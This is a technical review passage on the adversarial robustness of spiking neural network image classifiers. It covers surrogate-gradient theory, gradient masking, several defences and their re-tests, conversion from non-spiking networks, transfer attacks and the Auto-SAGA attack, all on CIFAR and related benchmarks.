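In a smooth network, a small gradient means a small response to small enough changes in the input. For a spiking network, "gradient" can mean two things. The true gradient of a directly encoded network is zero at almost every image. If that stopped attackers, undefended networks would be perfectly robust, but PGD fools them almost every time.

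The argument must therefore be about the surrogate gradient. But a narrower surrogate curve makes that gradient sparser by giving more neurons a slope of zero, without changing the network or its outputs. To demonstrate stability, a defence has to reduce how much the network's output changes when the input changes by a finite amount, such as 8/255 per pixel.

### A theorem about surrogate gradients

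Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, gave the argument its mathematical form. (This is a different team from the one that designed the random-rounding encoder in 2026.) They compared the damage an attacker can do with the damage from random noise of the same size. Let f(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and let every entry of δ lie between −1 and 1. Adversarial vulnerability is the largest possible value of (f(x + εδ) − f(x))², and random vulnerability is its average when the entries of δ are random. The proof has four steps:

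1. For a small ε, the change in f is approximately ε∇f · δ.
2. The worst δ matches the sign of every gradient entry, so adversarial vulnerability is ε²‖∇f‖₁², where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values.
3. Random entries partly cancel, which gives an average of ε²‖∇f‖₂²/3, where ‖∇f‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries.
4. The ratio of the two is 3‖∇f‖₁²/‖∇f‖₂². It is at least 3 and at most 3k, where k is the number of non-zero entries.

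If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image matter equally, the ratio is 9,216, and the worst change in f is 96 times as large as a typical random one. If only one value matters, the ratio is 3.

The theorem bounds a ratio, not vulnerability itself. A network that depended on a single pixel would have the lowest possible ratio however sensitive it was to that pixel. Halving every gradient entry would halve the attacker's effect without changing the ratio.

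The proof also assumes that surrogate gradients make the network differentiable, but the output of the network that classifies images still changes in jumps. The approximation in the proof's first step does not hold for those jumps, so the theorem does not cover the network under attack.

Liu and colleagues also offer the intuition that the penalty would ideally put each image at a local minimum of f, leaving attackers "unable to generate adversarial examples through gradient-based methods". That would also describe gradient masking, because f can be flat at an image and still drop steeply nearby.

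### A penalty that measures a finite change

The training method is better founded than the theorem. Counting non-zero entries is impractical during training, so Liu and colleagues penalise the sum of their absolute values instead. Computing that penalty exactly would mean backpropagating through a gradient, and spiking networks failed to train that way. The team therefore estimated it from two ordinary forward passes:

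penalty = |f(x + h·d) − f(x)| / h

Here d is the sign of the surrogate gradient and h is 0.01, about a third of the usual attack budget. The surrogate determines only the direction of the change. The difference in f is the real network's response to a finite change, so a network can't lower this penalty merely by having poor gradients at the original image.

However, the penalty tests only one direction per image, and a poor surrogate may give an unimportant one. It also tests the direction that should raise f, whereas an attacker wants to lower it. Liu and colleagues compute f from the spike counts of the correct class and its closest rival. If these counts are 6 and 2, f is 0.982. One more spike for the correct class raises f by 0.011, but one fewer lowers it by 0.029. The penalty can therefore underestimate how much an attack lowers f.

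They tested the method on networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with direct encoding and eight timesteps. To guard against a bad surrogate, they attacked each image with four gradients: STBP with a triangle, a sigmoid and an arctangent, and the rate-based RGA. An image counted as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeded. These are the accuracies with a budget of 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
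|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.0% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | With penalty | 85.9% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 21.9% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 91.0% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | With penalty | 85.6% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 29.0% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 67.4% | 10.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | With penalty | 60.4% | 19.8% | 18.1% | 13.3% |

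The penalty roughly doubled accuracy under attack or raised it further, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 7 points. It was much less effective without adversarial training. A WideResNet-16 trained with the penalty alone had 8.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD.

Liu and colleagues also varied the width of the surrogate. On the VGG-11, ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate left 33.7% accuracy with the penalty and 21.3% without it. When they tried 30 triangle widths on every image, accuracy fell to 27.1% and 16.2%. The penalty's advantage shrank only from 12.4 points to 10.9, but ten steps is a short attack.

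Testing with random noise requires no gradients. The team changed every pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.1, about three times the attack budget. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% to 67.5% for the undefended WideResNet-16, but only from 86.6% to 86.3% for the one trained with the penalty alone. The penalty had therefore made the network respond less to actual changes to its input, at least in random directions. Resisting random changes is much easier than resisting chosen ones, and the same network's accuracy was only 8.3% under Auto-PGD.

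### The 2026 re-test

Wang and colleagues included the penalty in their tests of adaptive surrogates. They used stronger adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255, and adding the penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point.

With the training surrogate, Auto-PGD succeeded on 60.8% of images, so robust accuracy appeared to be 39.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded on 77.0%, compared with 88.4% without the penalty.

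| Dataset | Training | Left by training surrogate | Left by adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | With penalty | 39.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | With penalty | 17.2% | 12.3% |

The older attack overestimated the accuracy of the penalised CIFAR-10 network by 16 points and that of the unpenalised one by 13, so the penalty seems to have made gradients slightly harder to follow. The penalised network's lead still shrank only from 14.6 points to 11.4, and on CIFAR-100 it did not shrink at all. Regularised adversarial training lost more than half of its lead on CIFAR-10 in the same tests.

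Changing the attack's settings did not remove the gain either. When Wang and colleagues raised the factor on the fluctuation term D, the network with the penalty kept 22.1% accuracy under attack, 11.4 points more than without it. Longer attacks could still reduce both figures, but the penalty's advantage has now held across several surrogates from two teams. Part of the robustness is probably real, possibly because the penalty uses a measured response.

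### Undefended networks with sparse gradients

A stronger claim is that some spiking networks have sparse gradients without any defence and are robust because of them. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports this for SEW-ResNets. The 50-layer network kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 22.7% for the best published result in the paper's comparison, a WideResNet-16 with regularised adversarial training.

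The undefended network was much less accurate on clean images, at 73.3% compared with 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was only 38.9%. Luu and Luu attribute the low accuracy to the same sparsity. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the pixels and for the early weights along largely the same path, so zeros on that path weaken both the attack and the training.

To test this, they replaced max pooling with average pooling in the SEW-ResNets. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small region and sends the gradient back only to that value. Average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole region. The change had these effects on CIFAR-10:

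| Layers | Clean, max | FGSM, max | PGD, max | Clean, average | FGSM, average | PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 73.8% | 47.0% | 34.3% | 75.8% | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| 34 | 74.2% | 49.2% | 37.0% | 76.2% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| 50 | 73.3% | 51.1% | 40.6% | 75.3% | 49.9% | 33.3% |

Models with denser gradients were less accurate under PGD, as the theory predicts. Gradient masking would produce the same result, because average pooling also gives the attacker a more complete gradient. FGSM accuracy fell by about one point at most, while PGD accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points, so most of the difference appeared only when the attacker could follow the gradient over several steps.

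Max pooling is particularly likely to mislead an attacker when its inputs are spikes. If three neurons in a region fire, all three tie for the largest value, but PyTorch, the software that Luu and Luu used, sends the gradient to only one of them. Silencing that neuron would not change the pooling output, because the other two would still fire.

The measured sparsity is also too small to explain much through the theorem. In the 18-layer network, up to 38% of the gradient entries at an operation were zero. If the same share of pixel gradients were zero, the limit on the ratio would fall from 9,216 to about 5,700. The worst change in f could still be 76 times a typical random one, down from 96.

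To rule out gradient masking, Luu and Luu measured the size of the gradient at each operation and found it stable. This rules out vanishing or exploding gradients, but a wrong surrogate can produce gradients of normal size that point in an unhelpful direction. The main attack was seven steps of PGD with a single arctangent surrogate. They report no results for longer attacks, other surrogates or adversarial inputs generated on other networks, any of which would have been a better check.

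Xu and colleagues tested a stronger attack, Auto-PGD, on a similar network, an undefended SEW ResNet-18. It fooled the network on 92.3% of the CIFAR-10 images the network had classified correctly. Based on the accuracies in the table, the seven-step PGD attack fooled the 18-layer network with max pooling on only about 53%. Both attacks used the same arctangent surrogate, so the surrogate can't explain this gap, but the attack algorithm might.

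The input encoding might also explain the apparent robustness. Luu and Luu used phase coding, which sends the binary digits of a pixel's brightness one at a time, with each spike counting half as much as the one before. With eight digits, a change from level 127 to level 128 turns 01111111 into 10000000, which changes every spike. An attacker needs a gradient through this step function as well, and the paper does not describe how the attack obtained one. Thermometer encoding also looked robust until Athalye and colleagues supplied such a gradient.

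Luu and Luu themselves call for stronger attacks on networks whose gradients are too sparse for ordinary white-box attacks to work. Until someone runs such attacks on these SEW-ResNets, gradient masking remains the more likely explanation for most of their apparent robustness.

### Moving potentials out of the surrogate's range

Two further defences act on the membrane potentials. *MPD-SGR* (AAAI 2026) is based on the fact that the pixel gradient contains the surrogate slopes of every layer, so the gradient shrinks when fewer potentials lie where these slopes are non-zero.

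The method treats the potentials in each channel of a layer as a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whose mean lies at μ relative to the threshold. The triangular surrogate is non-zero within a distance γ of the threshold, so the share of potentials that receive a gradient is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Training adds the average of Ω over all layers, channels and timesteps to the loss, with a weight of about 0.05. Both the threshold and γ were 1, so the penalty applies to potentials from 0 to 2.

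Ω can fall in two ways. If the mean falls, more neurons sit far below the threshold and need a larger change in input to fire, which makes the network more stable. Ω also falls if the spread grows. With the mean at the threshold, doubling σ from 1 to 2 reduces Ω from 68% to 38%. But if σ doubles because the network amplifies the neurons' inputs, the attacker's changes double too, and just as many neurons switch. In the trained networks, the mean fell and the spread grew, so Ω alone does not measure how much stability they gained.

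The attacks in *MPD-SGR* had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took seven steps of 0.01. These are the accuracies of VGG-11 networks with eight timesteps:

| Training | Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weight regularisation | 92.5% | 0.9% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | Sparsity penalty | 91.0% | 8.6% | 66.8% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary | Overlap penalty (Ω) | 91.6% | 20.6% | 70.4% | 9.0% |
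| Adversarial | Weight regularisation | 91.4% | 23.0% | 69.4% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial | Sparsity penalty | 88.3% | 28.6% | 61.3% | 17.1% |
| Adversarial | Overlap penalty (Ω) | 90.7% | 33.4% | 69.6% | 22.2% |

The overlap penalty did best under attack and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. However, the results depend heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient. With two timesteps and adversarial training, one VGG-11 kept 22.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack used STBP and 58.7% when it used the older rate gradient.

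The team varied the surrogate curve, but trained a new network for each one. Nobody has reported attacking a single trained network of this kind with several curves, as Xu and colleagues did for other defences. The results still hint at gradient masking. Networks trained with a rectangle, which gives no gradient outside its range, kept 15.8% and 18.2% accuracy under PGD on the two architectures. Those trained with a sigmoid, whose gradient never quite reaches zero, kept 9.3% and 8.8%. Because the networks differed as well as the curves, this comparison can't establish whether masking caused the gap.

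The paper checks for gradient masking with the same list that Kundu and colleagues used for HIRE-SNN, which has the weakness that all the attacks can share a poor surrogate gradient. The paper's noise tests are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of a network with the overlap penalty from 70.4% to 53.0%, and that of the weight-regularised network from 72.8% to 24.7%. The penalty therefore made the network's actual output steadier under random changes. It is unclear how much of the gain under PGD is equally real, because Wang and colleagues did not test this defence.

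### Threshold guarding and added noise

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026) pursues the same idea more directly. For every neuron, Threshold Guarding Optimization adds

max(0, margin − |V − θ|)

to the training loss, where V is the membrane potential and θ the threshold. The penalty is zero outside the margin and largest at the threshold. Its weight starts at zero and rises during training, because a strong penalty at the start prevents the network from learning. The trained network had about 40% fewer neurons near the threshold.

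Some neurons have to stay near the threshold for the network to classify images, so the method also adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to the membrane potentials. With a threshold of 1, increasing the potential of a neuron at the threshold by 0.03 then raises its firing probability by about two percentage points, instead of switching it from silent to firing. But the noise also makes neurons further from the threshold slightly sensitive to the same increase. If potentials are spread evenly around the threshold, the increase adds the same number of spikes on average with or without noise.

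Both this paper and *MPD-SGR* support their methods with a second theorem, which does not rely on surrogates. They divide the possible images into regions within which no neuron switches, treat the output in each region as a linear function Wx + b, and bound the attacker's effect by the largest W within reach. This reasoning suits ReLU networks, whose output changes smoothly within a region and does not jump between regions. In a directly encoded spiking network, only spikes pass beyond the first layer, so the output is constant within each region and W is zero. All of the attacker's effect comes from the jumps between regions, which the theorem leaves out.

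The attacks on threshold guarding used 7 to 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. A WideResNet-16 with four timesteps kept these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold guarding only | 11.7% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 21.2% | 17.5% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial, with threshold guarding | 42.5% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 20.1% |
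| Regularised adversarial | 23.9% | 19.8% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Regularised adversarial, with threshold guarding | 54.6% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 33.1% |

The defence mainly makes adversarial inputs take longer to find. Without adversarial training, the robustness disappeared by 40 attack steps, which agrees with the later tests that found almost none. With standard adversarial training, the defence's lead fell from 21 points to 7, and accuracy was still falling. On CIFAR-100, an adversarially trained VGG-11 was 4.5 points more accurate with the defence than without it after seven steps, but almost one point less accurate after 40.

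The paper also tested its two parts separately, on a VGG-11 with regularised adversarial training on CIFAR-100:

| Added to training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Threshold penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

The threshold penalty, which moves neurons away from the threshold, improved robustness to a one-step attack but slightly reduced it under a 40-step attack. At 40 steps, nearly all of the method's gain came from the noise. These results give little support to the idea that neurons near the threshold are what limits robustness.

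Because of the noise, the team ran some attacks with EOT, averaging three runs per step. On CIFAR-100, an adversarially trained WideResNet-16 with the defence kept 18.9% accuracy after seven steps of Auto-PGD and 7.5% after 40. Adversarial training alone kept 9.3% and 3.6%. The sparsity penalty kept 14.5% and 7.2%, so the defence's lead over it was almost gone after 40 steps. Even these accuracies are probably too high, because averaging three runs removes less than half of the gradient noise and the paper reports no tests with different surrogates.

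### A defence that masks gradients on purpose

*Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (Jiang, 2022) introduces neurons whose membrane potentials oscillate, as those of biological neurons do. It reports that networks of these neurons resist attacks better than networks of ordinary leaky neurons, but it does not claim that small gradients mean stability.

The defence then replaces the form of the oscillation, which hides the gradients used in training. The attacker instead follows the gradients of "fake" neurons and produces inputs that do not fool the network. Jiang reports that this works against one-step and iterative attacks about as well as adversarial training does for non-spiking networks, with much less computation. Jiang presents the method as the first defence for spiking networks based on masking surrogate gradients.

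A white-box attacker could still use the defended network in the forward pass and the original oscillation, or any other smooth substitute, in the backward pass. An attacker who transferred adversarial inputs from a network with ordinary neurons would not need the gradients that the defence hides.

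## Spiking and non-spiking networks under comparable attacks

Most of the tests so far compared one spiking network with another. To find out whether spikes themselves make a network harder to fool, researchers need to compare a spiking network with a non-spiking one that has the same architecture, the same training and nearly the same accuracy on clean images, and attack both with the same budget.

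Clean accuracy matters because adversarial training trades it for robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), Ozan Özdenizci and Robert Legenstein trained a non-spiking VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 three times, with training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. As the budget grew, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.1% and then 85.1%, while accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 rose from 21.2% to 36.6% and then 53.4%. A spiking network with clean accuracy two or three points below that of a non-spiking network could therefore be 15 points more robust just because it was trained with a larger budget.

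The attack also has to be equally strong on both networks, which is the hardest condition to meet because the attacker has exact gradients only for the non-spiking one. The result is convincing if the spiking network does worse even under a weaker attack, but if it does better, the weaker attack may be the only reason.

### Converting a robust network

The closest approach to a matched pair comes from conversion, because the spiking network then starts with the non-spiking network's weights. Özdenizci and Legenstein converted networks that were already robust, for a practical reason. Each PGD step on a spiking network requires backpropagation through every timestep, so many spiking defences train on one-step attacks. A non-spiking network can train on ten-step attacks at much lower cost. Their method has four stages:

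1. Train a non-spiking network on adversarial images from ten steps of PGD, usually with a budget of 2/255.
2. Copy its weights into a spiking network of the same shape, with integrate-and-fire neurons, direct encoding and eight timesteps.
3. Set the thresholds layer by layer from training images, as in earlier conversion methods. Then multiply them by 0.3 on CIFAR-10, or 0.1 on CIFAR-100, so that more spikes get through.
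4. Fine-tune the weights and thresholds with the TRADES loss, using one-step adversarial images with a budget of 2/255.

After the third stage alone, the network performs no better than chance, partly because its normalisation layers still need new averages for spiking inputs. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 reaches 87.3% after one pass through the training images and 92.1% after 60 passes.

Nearly all of the robustness comes from the non-spiking source network. When the source had undergone standard adversarial training, the finished spiking network kept 13.2% accuracy under the team's PGD attack at 8/255, and 10.0% when the fine-tuning used no adversarial images. With an ordinary source and the full adversarial fine-tuning, it kept only 0.7%. A spiking network trained from scratch with the fine-tuning objective kept 6.7%.

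### Nineteen gradients for every image

Özdenizci and Legenstein repeated the attack on the spiking networks with 19 different gradients to make it as strong as possible. Sixteen came from surrogate curves: five triangles, five rectangles and six exponentials of different widths and heights. The other three were the ReLU copy, the older rate-based gradient and a straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of every spike as 1. An image counted as correctly classified only if all 19 attacks failed on it.

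The ensemble is stronger than its best member because different gradients succeed on different images. These are the accuracies of three spiking VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255:

| Network | Training surrogate | Best single gradient | All 19 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised adversarial training (SNN-RAT) | 45.0% | 36.9% | 32.8% |
| Converted, standard adversarial source | 53.6% | 39.3% | 33.9% |
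| Converted, TRADES source | 71.5% | 46.7% | 41.4% |

The most effective gradient was an exponential for SNN-RAT, a narrow triangle for the second network and the rate-based gradient for the third. All three networks were trained with the same triangular surrogate, but it misled the attacker most on the converted networks, possibly because they learn their firing thresholds while SNN-RAT fixes them at 1. A triangle that suits one network may therefore be too wide for another. The straight-through estimator was almost useless, lowering accuracy by less than one point on the network with the TRADES source.

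### The spiking copy against its source

The next table compares the converted networks with the networks they were converted from, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The networks are VGG-11s for CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-16s for CIFAR-100. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

| Source training and dataset | Non-spiking, clean | Non-spiking, PGD | Spiking, clean | Spiking, PGD with training surrogate | Spiking, PGD with ensemble |
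|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 21.2% | 92.1% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 32.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% | 19.7% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 27.5% | 91.5% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 9.5% | 70.0% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 10.7% | 67.8% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 14.7% | 67.1% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

When the attack uses only the training surrogate, the spiking networks seem more robust on CIFAR-10 by 16 to 29 points. Under the ensemble attack, the non-spiking networks lead by 8 to 13 points. They also lead in all three pairs on CIFAR-100. The spiking networks have slightly lower clean accuracy too, so they did not trade robustness for accuracy.

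The spiking networks faced 19 attacks, while the non-spiking ones faced one attack plus AutoAttack, a standard set of four that includes Auto-PGD. AutoAttack reduced the non-spiking networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, 27.6% and 22.0%, in the order of the table. The strongest attack on the spiking networks, an Auto-PGD ensemble that steers each image towards nine wrong classes in turn, reduced their accuracy to 9.2%, 16.1% and 13.1%. The non-spiking networks still score higher, and the adaptive surrogates that Wang and colleagues introduced later might lower the spiking scores further.

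The comparison doesn't prove that spikes make a network weaker. Fine-tuning on one-step attacks may have removed some of the robustness the weights started with, and nobody fine-tuned the non-spiking networks in the same way as a control. Özdenizci and Legenstein report only that they saw no white-box advantage for spiking networks.

### Earlier spiking defences under the ensemble

The team also attacked the published SNN-RAT networks. Under seven steps of PGD with the training surrogate, the original accuracies were 21.2% on CIFAR-10 and 11.3% on CIFAR-100, and Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced them. The ensemble gave these results:

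| Network | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Converted (TRADES), CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 23.6% | 19.2% | 17.6% | 16.1% |
| SNN-RAT, CIFAR-100 | 69.3% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Converted (MART), CIFAR-100 | 67.1% | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

On both datasets, SNN-RAT's accuracy under attack was less than half the reported figure. Conversion produced a better spiking defence, with about twice SNN-RAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its advantage comes from training without spikes.

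On Tiny-ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the ensemble also attacked a Poisson-encoded network whose normalisation layers adapt to each timestep. Its designers had claimed that this helps robustness. The network kept 11.9% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 0.05% for a directly encoded network with ordinary training and 19.7% for a converted network with the same number of timesteps. The attack on the Poisson network averaged each gradient over only two runs, so the network's true accuracy under attack is probably lower.

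### The same attack can be stronger on one network

An attack that doesn't use gradients can run identically on spiking and non-spiking networks, though this may not settle which is more robust. Square Attack is the usual choice. It changes random square patches of an image and uses the network's output to determine which changes bring the network closer to a mistake, keeping only those.

After 5,000 attack queries per image, a spiking VGG-11 converted from a non-spiking network with standard adversarial training kept 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the non-spiking network kept 33.0%. Özdenizci and Legenstein interpret this as better black-box robustness, in agreement with the early study by Sharmin and colleagues.

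Their white-box results suggest another explanation. PGD with the ensemble reduced the same spiking network's accuracy to 13.2%, so Square Attack missed adversarial inputs for at least 37% of the test images. The corresponding figure for the non-spiking network is 12%. Square Attack was therefore less effective against the spiking network, even though the procedure was the same. A spiking network's output changes in jumps, so a random search may get poorer feedback about which perturbations help. The spiking network's higher score matters if an attacker can send only a few thousand queries, but it doesn't mean that the network has fewer adversarial inputs.

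### Removing most of the connections

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, extended the method to networks with few connections, which need less memory. Before conversion, they learned a score for each connection in the non-spiking network, based on how much it matters under attack, and deleted the connections with the lowest scores. The spiking network inherited the remaining connections and their weights.

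The weights mattered much more than the pattern of connections. With 90% of the connections removed, a converted VGG-16 had 21.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Auto-PGD ensemble at 8/255. A spiking network with the same pattern, trained from scratch, had 7.1%, and one with a random pattern had 8.8%.

Schmolli and colleagues also report the accuracy of the non-spiking sources. The spiking networks in the table faced ten steps of PGD with the ensemble, and the non-spiking ones faced ten steps of ordinary PGD.

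| Dataset and network | Type | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full VGG-16 | Non-spiking | 93.1% | 82.2% | 63.9% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, full VGG-16 | Spiking | 92.0% | 74.9% | 59.8% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% removed | Non-spiking | 92.3% | 79.8% | 59.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% removed | Spiking | 89.5% | 69.9% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100, full WideResNet-28 | Non-spiking | 67.5% | 46.1% | 27.7% | 8.2% |
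| CIFAR-100, full WideResNet-28 | Spiking | 69.6% | 40.8% | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, full VGG-11 | Non-spiking | 57.7% | 39.6% | 23.5% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, full VGG-11 | Spiking | 58.0% | 25.8% | 8.9% | – |

The spiking networks lead only on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, by about 3 to 4 points. Part of that lead depends on the attack being short. With 40 steps, the full spiking VGG-16's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 25.8%, and the sparse one's from 26.1% to 24.3%. Under Auto-PGD, the sparse spiking network led by less than two points. The spiking networks also received 80 extra passes of adversarial fine-tuning, which could account for a small gain.

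The Tiny-ImageNet pair is the closest to a fair match, since clean accuracy differs by only 0.3 points. The spiking network was about 14 points less accurate under attack at both budgets. Using only the rate-based gradient RGA would have hidden most of that gap, because that attack left the spiking network with 34.7% and 16.4% accuracy.

### Adversarial images that do not transfer

Several claims that spiking networks are more robust rely on transferred images, which are made to fool one network and then tested on another. Xu and colleagues measured how often such images transfer among 12 classifiers, including spiking networks, conventional convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them using attention layers. For each pair, they chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that both networks classified correctly and attacked one network with a perturbation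 budget of 0.031. They counted how many of the resulting images the other network misclassified and reported the result for the most successful of four attacks.

Adversarial images made on ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, fooled a spiking SEW ResNet only 8.1% of the time, and no spiking network produced images that fooled a transformer more than 10.1% of the time. But images made on a non-spiking ResNet fooled a converted spiking ResNet 99.1% of the time, evidently because the two networks had nearly the same weights.

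The SEW ResNet would look about 92% robust on the images it normally classifies correctly if it were tested with the adversarial images made using the transformer. But when Xu and colleagues attacked such a network directly, they fooled it on 92.3% of images.

Shared architecture or weights also seem to matter at least as much as spiking to whether the same attack fools two networks. When crafted on the better source network in each pair, ordinary attacks fooled both a non-spiking VGG-16 and a directly trained spiking VGG-16 on 75.8% of images. They fooled both the SEW ResNet and a converted VGG-16, which are both spiking networks, on only 15.3%.

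The transfer tests of Özdenizci and Legenstein show how much the choice of source can change the result. They attacked converted networks whose non-spiking sources had ordinary training. One set of adversarial images came from the non-spiking source, and another from a second spiking network that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. These accuracies remained at 8/255:

| Dataset | Images from the non-spiking source | Images from the second spiking network | White-box attack |
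|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| SVHN | 89.2% | 15.0% | 10.4% |

Someone who used only the non-spiking source would conclude that the SVHN network is almost immune to black-box attack. An attacker who suspects that the target is a spiking network can train one too, and most of the protection disappears. (For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, images from the non-spiking source were the more effective ones, so a careful test should use both.)

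This problem also affects a recent claim about networks whose simulated neurons include dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* compares these detailed networks with conventional ones on one-step FGSM images made on a conventional 20-layer ResNet. With fully connected layers and an attack strength of 0.2, the detailed networks were on average 5.2 points more accurate on MNIST and 3.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. With convolutional layers, the lead on MNIST was only 0.5 points. Such differences could arise simply because the conventional targets resemble the ResNet more closely.

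### One image that fools both kinds of network

If images rarely transfer between spiking networks and transformers, a defender might run both and trust an answer only when they agree. To test this idea, Xu and colleagues developed Auto-SAGA, the Auto Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which searches for a single image that both networks misclassify. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the pixel gradient for each network, using a surrogate for the spiking one. For a transformer, multiply the gradient by a map of where the network's attention falls.
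2. Add the gradients together, each with its own weight α, and move every pixel one step in the direction of the sum's sign.
3. Clip the image to the perturbation budget.
4. Adjust the weights α to reduce the lead of the correct class over its closest rival.

The fourth stage uses the derivative of the sign function. Like the derivative of a spike, this derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Xu and colleagues again substitute a smooth curve. An earlier version of the attack used fixed weights, which work badly when one network's gradient dominates the sum. Auto-SAGA finds new weights for each image at every iteration.

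These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images on which the attacks fooled both networks:

| Pair | Best attack on a single network | Fixed weights | Auto-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 and SEW ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 93.8% |
| ViT-L-16 and trained spiking VGG-16 | 10.7% | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L-16 and converted VGG-16 | 9.5% | 28.4% | 92.7% |
| Non-spiking VGG-16 and SEW ResNet | 18.5% | 26.6% | 90.4% |
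| SEW ResNet and converted VGG-16 | 15.3% | 18.4% | 61.6% |

For almost 94% of the images, a single small change fools both the transformer and the SEW ResNet. Ordinary attacks miss these shared adversarial images because they optimize a change only to fool the network being attacked. Low transfer therefore means that an attack on one network is unlikely to fool the other by chance, not that the two networks have separate weaknesses.

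### The claim of doubled robustness

Despite these results, *MPD-SGR* cites a natural advantage in robustness as a reason to use spiking networks in autonomous driving, even though they are less accurate.

The most prominent recent case for a real advantage comes from much of the team behind SNN-RAT. In *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Ding, Yu and colleagues report up to twice the robustness of non-spiking networks on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the way a spiking network processes information over time, which their method tries to exploit. The encoder sends the most important information in the earliest spikes, so the network can produce its output before the last timestep and later disturbances have less effect. They also train the network to use the order of the spikes, and they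 use a mixture of encodings to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images.

This argument is more specific than the older ones about leak and coarse coding, because stopping early does remove any influence of later spikes. Whether it stops an attacker depends on whether the attacker's changes reach the early spikes. An attacker who alters an image before encoding can concentrate on the pixels that produce the earliest spikes, which leaves the network less time to collect evidence that would correct the mistake. As with phase coding, a white-box attack also needs a good substitute gradient for the encoder.

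The research group's summary of the article reports the factor of two but not the attack, number of steps or budget behind it. A ratio alone is little evidence of practical robustness. Under white-box PGD, the spiking VGG5 of Sharmin and colleagues was also twice as accurate as the network it was compared with, but its accuracy was below 4%. The natural test of the new claim would be an attack that uses an ensemble of surrogates and a gradient through the encoder.

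### A detector that fails in a different way

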